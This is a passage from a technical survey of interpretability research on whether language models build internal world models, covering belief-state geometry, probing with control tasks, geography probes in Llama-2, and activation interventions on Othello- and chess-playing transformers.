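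| Tokens so far | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance of a 1 after one more 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In all three rows the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a predictor that only had to predict that token could treat the rows as the same. But if the next token is 0, the correct predictions for the token after it are completely different across the rows. A predictor that had merged the three beliefs would no longer have the information to choose between those predictions.

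A theorem in computational mechanics, the theory of optimal prediction that Shai and colleagues use, makes this a requirement for a recurrent network, which has to carry all its information about earlier tokens forward in one summary. For transformers it is only a hypothesis, because a transformer can recompute the belief from the earlier tokens.

### Finding belief states in activations

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with a 64-number residual stream on sequences from small hidden Markov models. One of these Markov models, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs an ideal reader can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The team fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the map's output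 showed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it collapsed to a point at the centre when the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting the map.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network that tracked only those probabilities would have produced the same fractal. A better test used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal reader of this process passes through 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. When the team combined the activations from all layers, distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). No single layer represented the whole belief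 state, and the final layer represented it poorly, as expected for a layer that only has to produce the next prediction.

Shai and colleagues didn't change the activations to test whether the networks used these beliefs. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So perfect prediction doesn't require this geometry, though ordinary training produced it.

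Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested a case closer to language. Gemma 2 wrote ordinary-looking text while a program pushed its activations towards one of eight unrelated features. At each token, the active feature had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A 110-million-parameter model trained only on this text tracked which feature was active. A linear readout identified the feature 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

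Most of this success didn't depend on learning the ring. A control model whose training text jumped between the eight features at random scored 52% on the same documents. Clearer evidence that the first model had learned the ring came from its average activations for the eight features, which fitted the true circular order better than any of the 2,519 alternatives. However, the ring was a minor part of the representation, explaining 38% of the variation between those averages at one layer.

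Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ready-made language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. Late in the sequences, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the team intervened on the part of the activations that encoded the belief, the models predicted about as well as before, except when the team substituted an unrelated belief, which made the predictions much worse.

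This is better evidence than the toy networks provide, because it covers whether the models use their representations as well as whether they form them, and the processes were new to the models. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well. The final predictions of the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses roughly the last four letters. Its activations contained more information about the hidden state than it used in those predictions.

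### When next-token training teaches a shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task on which the training signal for planning disappears. The input lists, in random order, the connections of a graph in which several arms lead out from a central node. It also names the start, which is the central node, and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from start to goal. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because each node has only one predecessor.

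During training, the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens, which is called *teacher-forcing*. After the first step along the arm, it can therefore find each next node by looking up the connection that starts at the node it was just given. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

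Only the first step's token is hard to predict, because it requires choosing the right arm. Once the model has learned the cheat, the other tokens have almost no loss left, so it has to learn the entire backward search from the loss on that one token. A search with most of its steps right still picks the wrong arm, so partial progress doesn't reduce the loss. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 combinations to try.

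The models fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape their accuracy was about 1 divided by the number of arms, the same as guessing. This held for a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. In ordinary use, a model supplies its own first step. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how one wrong choice can lead to a cascade of errors, because the model was never trained on its own mistakes.

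Training on the path in reverse order largely solved the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the revealed answer with uninformative tokens, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs, models learned the task and solved new examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) accepts this as evidence that teacher-forcing causes the problem, but notes that the remedy didn't work consistently.

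These results are consistent with the experiments on pre-caching. Training on a later token encourages early preparation only if the model still needs that preparation when it predicts the token. In the sines task, preparing early was by far the easiest way to get the later sums right. In the graph task, the revealed answer made preparation unnecessary, so training on the later tokens gave the model almost no signal to prepare early. How often ordinary text resembles either task is unknown. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that some novels resemble the graph task, because the author has to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page.

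The failure also involves planning that the model doesn't write down. If the training examples had spelled out the backward path before the answer, each step would have been easy to learn. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on answers it writes itself, so training doesn't reveal the correct earlier steps.

### What the theory leaves undetermined

Even perfect prediction would not fix what a model's internal representations look like. In Wang (2026), *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, the probability of a token $v$ is proportional to $\exp(E_v^\top \Theta)$, where $E_v$ is a vector for the token and $\Theta$ is the model's representation of the context. For any invertible matrix $A$,

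$$E_v^\top \Theta = (A^{-\top}E_v)^\top (A\Theta)$$

so stretching or rotating one set of vectors and adjusting the other to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Which version a model ends up with depends on its architecture and on how training proceeds.

Some structure follows from accurate prediction. Wang proves that, under certain conditions, tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But the guarantee includes an error term, the square root of the ratio of the prediction error to the rarer token's frequency. If that token makes up one in 100,000 tokens and the prediction error is 0.0001, the term is about 3.2. The greatest possible distance is 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. A sceptic could also point out that similarity of contexts is itself a statistical property of text.

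The belief-state argument has a similar gap. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect a network to learn the belief states of the smallest one. If two different worlds would produce identical text, a model trained on that text could not learn to distinguish them. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning could therefore still be right, even if a model tracks much of the structure behind the text.

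The number of possible states is also a problem. An Othello board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ arrangements, though a real game could reach only some of them. No residual stream could give each board its own dimension, but it could store the squares separately. Shai and colleagues conclude that for realistic games and for language, any belief state must be compressed, but their theory doesn't determine what a network would keep or discard.

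## Reading internal states with probes

A *probe* is a small model trained to read one chosen property from another model's activations. Probes test the weakest of the four claims, which is that a model represents something.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the latitude of cities. They run a list of city names through the model, record the residual stream activations at the last token of each name, and label them with the city's true latitude. They set some cities aside, use the rest to find the weights that best predict latitude from the activations, and then test those weights on the cities they set aside.

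If each row of the matrix $A$ holds the activations for one city and $Y$ holds the latitudes, the usual method (ridge regression) chooses the weights

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term penalises errors. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training cities. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second penalty.

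Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Three training cities have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and latitudes of 10, 40 and 50 degrees. With $\lambda = 0$ the best weights are 10 and 40, which fit all three cities exactly. Two held-out cities have activations (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.25), so the probe predicts 45 and 20 degrees. If the true latitudes are 48 and 22, the errors are 3 and 2 degrees. The usual score compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the average latitude, which here is 35:

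$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2} = 1 - \frac{3^2+2^2}{13^2+13^2} \approx 0.96$$

A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

Testing the probe on held-out cities is essential because, as Li and colleagues point out, a linear map almost certainly exists from activations with very many dimensions to any modest set of labels. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 300 cities, a linear probe could usually fit random latitudes perfectly, but it would then fail on new cities.

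### Place and time in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this method on the Llama-2 base models. They collected six sets of about 20,000 to 40,000 names each. They also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. The table shows $R^2$ on held-out names.

| Names | Property | Linear probe, 7 billion parameters | Linear probe, 70 billion | Nonlinear probe, 70 billion |
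|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

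The nonlinear probe did hardly any better, so a weighted sum of the activations can recover nearly all the information they contain about place and time. Accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the serious objection that their own probe could score very well even if the model had no information about where any country lies. Suppose the model only has one feature for being in Kenya, another for being in Norway and so on. The probe could give each feature a weight equal to that country's latitude. It would then put every place at the centre of its country, but all the geography would have come from the researcher's labels.

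To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. Their error measure is the fraction of other places that the probe puts nearer to the right spot than the place being tested, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents the layout, because features for regions that cross national borders could have the same effect.

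### How much the probe learns by itself

In the country example, the probe supplies knowledge that the model lacks, and a more flexible probe can supply more. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, for parts of speech. Each word in a sentence has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

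A *control task* assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses it wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its high score on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points.

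The nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe correctly labelled it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe found "proper noun" and "looks plural" separately in the activations and combined them itself.

Another check is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's vectors for individual words through a recurrent network with random parameters.

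| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Nonlinear probe: accuracy | Nonlinear probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Training the network seems to have added almost nothing to the probe's accuracy, because most words have one usual part of speech and knowing the word is nearly enough to predict it. The selectivity scores suggest that the probe on ELMo's second layer relied less on word identity. Training made a clearer difference on the harder task of identifying which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. A simple probe scored 79.9% on this task with the untrained network and 89.7% with ELMo's first layer.

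Selectivity has problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solver would just memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe was the least selective on control tasks, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a result, but it seems unwise to rank probes by it.

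A control is more useful when it imitates the specific shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning will work when transplanted. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probes are therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

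### A map made from word counts

The strongest objection to the geography result is that a probe that finds a map in Llama-2 might only be reading a compressed table of which words occur near which. Such a table might already contain a rough map, because places near each other share languages, climates, institutions and neighbours, and so tend to appear in text with the same words. Controls that use random tags or a random network don't address this objection.

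The idea is older than large language models. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compared several early models with Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. It found that the fixed vectors were a strong baseline for predicting city coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work but thought it used too few cities and models that were too small. They didn't try fixed vectors on their own much larger dataset.

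Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, represented each place by the average of the fixed vectors for the words in its name and fitted the same kind of linear probe. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, computed from the words around links to each article and from the articles it is linked with. For comparison, he probed Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model. The results below are for the 5,984 held-out places that have an article vector.

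| Representation | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Fixed vectors, with no network processing the name, recover about half the variation in where places are, or nearly 80% if the vectors come from the right article. For historical figures, article vectors predicted the year of death about as well as Llama-2 did (0.80 versus 0.82).

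Barenholtz also looked for words that could explain the map. The names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those further west were closer to words like "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these words roughly locate a place, though none of them gives a coordinate. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why linear probes can read positions in space and time from such vectors. In one of its experiments, the researchers deleted every count of one month appearing near another, and the vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The order must have come from other words, presumably seasonal ones.

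Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the original argument from the probes. But Llama-2 may still have more than those associations, and some of Barenholtz's own results suggest that it does.

Article vectors match Pythia on $R^2$, but their median error is about twice as large. Because $R^2$ squares the errors, a few predictions on the wrong side of the world can lower the score substantially even when most are much closer. The article vectors also have an advantage because they already identify the place, while Llama-2 has to identify it from a string of tokens. A probe on Llama-2's input vectors, averaged over the name, scores only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so most of the improvement comes from computation inside the network.

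Barenholtz answers that this improvement comes mainly from identifying the right country. A predictor that is given only a place's country, and outputs the average position of places there, reaches an $R^2$ of 0.96 or more, better than Llama-2. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only 0.35, which is much better than the 0.06 for averaged word vectors but too weak to map any one country well.

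However, training a probe on the whole world does little to make it accurate within countries, because the distances between countries dominate its errors. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that country membership could linearly predict, and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 contains a fair amount of information about where places are within their countries, beyond what these word vectors account for. Gurnee and Tegmark's score of 0.80 for places in the United States also supports this, although some of those names include the state.

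The strongest evidence against a world map comes from Barenholtz, who trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. Every representation did worse than guessing the average. The test is rather harsh for longitude, which isn't a linear function of position on a globe, so a linear probe could fail even if the model represented the globe perfectly. Latitude is much closer to linear, but Llama-2 still scored −0.22 on it.

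The two sides may also be less opposed than they appear. The spelling of "Mombasa" doesn't reveal its latitude, so a model that correctly places a name held out for testing must have stored information about that place during training. If the model got that information from the words that appear near the name, it is still information about where Mombasa is. The probes can't settle whether training organised it into a single layout or left it as a large set of regional associations.

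### Word order and impossible events

Sentences that differ only in word order make a stricter test. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" have exactly the same average word vector, so if a probe on a model's activations can distinguish them, it must be using something the model computed from word order.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) included such pairs in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, the Brown University study of how models represent the plausibility of events. They used four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, meaning it makes no sense. The main set of sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which had found that people give impossible and inconceivable events the same near-zero likelihood but easily tell them apart. The sentences in the four categories are about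 equally rare in ordinary text, so a model can't sort them by how often they appeared in its training text.

The probe was simpler than ridge regression. For each pair of sentences from two categories, Lepori and colleagues subtracted one sentence's activations at the full stop from the other's, then averaged these differences over many pairs to get a direction in activation space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction. The probe has little room to learn the task by itself, because only the choice of layer is tuned.

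The researchers tested the directions on three other collections of sentences, using models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified pairs at least as well as the model's own sentence probabilities did, and they clearly beat random directions. Brown University's account of the study gives an accuracy of about 85%. In smaller models the results were mixed.

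Both the directions and sentence probability worked on the reordered sentences, but only the directions reliably sorted pairs in which the nonsensical sentence was made of related words. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense, while "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is merely odd. Sentence probability was systematically wrong on these pairs, apparently because microscopes are so closely associated with research.

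The directions also reflected finer differences in people's judgements. Lepori and colleagues used positions along three of them in Gemma-2-9B to predict how many people would call an event possible.

| Event | People who called it possible | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
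| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions are better evidence of an internal intuition than the map is, because they worked for kinds of nonsense absent from the sentences used to find them. Those sentences treated abstract things as physical (baking a cake inside a sigh), while two of the test collections had lifeless things acting like people. A sceptic could still argue that the model learned which kinds of noun go with which verbs, which is also a pattern in text. But that pattern would be over categories of things, which is more general than counts of neighbouring words.

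Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked instead for the layout of small scenes. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, and nonlinear probes did no better. On its own, this is weak evidence that the model represents the layout, because a probe could get the same result if the model had only retained the word "above" from the sentence.

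If the model represents space, the direction for "below" should be the reverse of the one for "above", and adding "above" to "right" should give "diagonally above and to the right". After Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to the three dimensions in which the relations varied most, these sums were off from the correct diagonals by about 6 degrees on average, compared with about 67 degrees in the full activations. In the full activations, "left" and "right" were within 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees away from it, which is close to being unrelated. This consistent geometry is present in a small part of the activations, and reducing them to three dimensions discards most of what doesn't fit it.

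### From reading to using

If a probe works on held-out cases and beats controls for the obvious shortcuts, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. But a failed probe doesn't establish that the model lacks a representation of the property. A linear probe can fail because the model encodes the property nonlinearly, and the low scores for New York City may mean only that many of the names are obscure.

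Accurate decoding also doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that their probes may combine simpler features, and that the model may use only those simpler features. But they found one neuron in Llama-2-7B whose value tracked release dates, and setting it to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. In the study of spatial relations, pushing the activations along a relation's direction made the model name that relation in 74.3% of all trials, but in only 5% of trials for "behind", which the probes could read almost perfectly.

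## Whether models use the states that probes find

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers change the activations that encode that information and check whether the output changes to match. The best-known of these interventions involve a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves.

### Changing an activation

Suppose a probe reads who owns the disc on one square, and that it needs only two activations, with values 1 and 2. Its weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so it computes 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and a positive result means that the disc belongs to the opponent. The two weights also form a direction $p$, and the researcher moves the activations $x$ along it:

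$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. With $\alpha = -4$ the activations become −1.4 and −1.2, and the probe now computes −1.8, so it assigns the disc to the current player. The remaining layers then run as usual on the changed values.

The evidence comes from the network's next prediction, because arithmetic guarantees the probe's new reading. The researcher works out from the rules which moves would be legal if that disc belonged to the other player, and compares them with the moves the network now predicts. A change in the output isn't enough, since almost any disturbance will cause one.

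The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* uses a story about a crow to explain how changing an internal state can show whether a model uses it. The crow sits outside a window, hears two people call out their Othello moves, and begins to call out legal moves itself. The players find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their board. One of them rearranges the seeds, and the crow's next call is a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

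### A network trained only on moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly show who owns each square now.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next move in games of Othello. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The input did not show that the tokens stood for squares, which squares were neighbours, or that there were two players. They trained one network on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the first network's top prediction was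 illegal 5.17% of the time and the second's 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check for memorisation, the team made another training set of 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate on move lists it had never seen was still only 0.02%. Different lists can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may have appeared in training.

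The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

For the interventions, Li and colleagues used the nonlinear probe on the network trained on random games. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to add, so they adjusted the activations repeatedly, each time in the way that most reduced the error between the probe's output and the board they wanted. When they edited only one layer, the change didn't last. In one example, a probe on the next layer found the old colour again, presumably because that layer had recomputed it from information the edit hadn't touched. So they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

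If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's ten most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so a case with any mistake has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the cases had none.

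Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, such as boards with two separate groups of discs. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without an edit. This is the more impressive result, because a network that only matched the game so far to similar games from training would have had no such games to match.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this paper didn't impress her, because the linear probes had failed and a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to work out the board by itself from a compressed list of moves. The edits to unreachable boards were already evidence against this explanation, but it was the next paper that changed her mind.

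Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because their labels were black and white instead of the current player's discs and the opponent's. Suppose an activation is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turns, +1 means a black disc, and on White's turns, a white one. A linear probe for black discs must give this activation the same weight on every turn, so it can't be right for both players' turns. A nonlinear probe can reverse the sign depending on whose turn it is.

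Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the best accuracy was 99.6%, compared with about 75% when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". The "mine" and "yours" labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

A single direction per square was now enough to intervene on the model. Adding it to change a disc's owner left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found a linear representation of the board, even in a network with one layer. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, recreated the probes and reported near-perfect edits. Mitchell and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the claims by Nanda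 and colleagues.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven kinds of language model with up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model gave an illegal move as its top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were 2.8% to 6.2%.

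Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's, instead of using probes. After mapping, the average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies provided, but that seems doubtful. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions on random games were illegal 27% to 38% of the time. Models that process the same lists of moves could also resemble each other for simpler reasons, such as tracking how far the game has gone. Because Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit any activations, their results replicate the playing ability but not the evidence that the networks use a board.

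### Many local rules

Even if a network uses an internal board, it may compute that board with rules that are sometimes wrong. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a training programme under Nanda, describes one such rule in the first two layers of the original network. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then have to correct it.

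The group also examined how the network gets from the board to legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can each make a move legal. For 75.2% of these patterns, the group found a neuron in the fifth to seventh layers that was active almost exactly when the board contained one of a small set of patterns. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early on. The group's best guess is that the whole network is a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

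Some readers replied in the comments that local rules might be what an efficient algorithm looks like in this kind of network. A short program that checks for legal moves would also look like a long series of small checks to someone watching the processor. The obvious way to work out the board is to update it after each move, but that can take 60 steps and the network has only eight layers. The network also can't start from the board it worked out for the previous move, because that board isn't ready until the late layers.

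Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network uses more than one method. From about the thirtieth move, it often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so rough rules may be enough. But edits to the network's internal board after the thirtieth move still worked, averaging 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them. The internal board evidently affects the predictions even when the network could often predict legal moves without it.

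Mitchell accepts that the network uses its encoding of the board, but after the report on heuristics she doubts that this amounts to an abstract model. She compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets well by adding many special corrections, and notes that the network couldn't easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. That example is a little unfair, since a network with 60 tokens has none for the extra squares. A fairer test would add the missing tokens and check whether the trained network learns the larger game faster than a new one. But she is right that the edits don't test this kind of transfer, because they changed only the position and not the rules or the size of the board. They also can't show whether the network treats two move orders the same way when they lead to the same board, which requires tests on whole sequences.

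### Chess from human games

The successful edits had all been on networks trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the earlier attempts with human games had failed for lack of data. He trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict the written moves of 16 million Lichess chess games one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes on it identified the contents of squares with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

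For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations, without changing the written game. He then sampled five moves and checked whether each was legal on the real board and on a board without the piece.

| 50-million-parameter network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
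|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

In some cases the edited network treated the deleted piece's square as empty. At least 6.6% of its moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving the queen onto the square where a deleted pawn still stood. The first column therefore makes it unlikely that the edit only discouraged the network from moving that piece, although that would be enough to raise the second column.

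Human games also reflect how good the players are. A probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones 90.5% of the time. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in weak games from those in strong games and added the difference to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In ordinary games, it raised the rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. The likely explanation is that random moves resemble weak play, so a network trained to predict what comes next continues with bad moves, even though it can play better ones.

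### Changing what the instructions mean

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, addressed Mitchell's worry about probes differently. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Five instructions make the robot move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the grids the program produced from them, but never the grids in between. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

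Probes were then trained to read the robot's position and direction, and whether it faced an obstacle, after each instruction. A probe could score well because the model tracked the robot, or because the model stored the list of instructions and the probe learned to carry them out.

To separate these explanations, Jin and Rinard kept the activations and changed the meanings of the instructions. One version swapped left and right turns. Another gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They calculated where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to read that from the old activations. If the activations contained only a list of instructions, a probe should be able to learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

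| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The real meanings were always the easiest to read, so the activations seem to contain more than a list. But the two-layer probe still scored 76.1 when all the meanings had changed, which shows how much a flexible probe can work out by itself. The real meanings might also have been easier to read because the text before each program included the final grids, which those meanings had produced, and the model could have just kept those grids in its activations. The experiment changed the labels for the probes, not the model, so it is evidence about what the model represents but not about whether the model uses it.

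Jin and Rinard trained their model only to predict the next token. Bender and Koller thought such a learner would need a built-in ability to interpret tests, which this model didn't have.

### Where interventions can mislead

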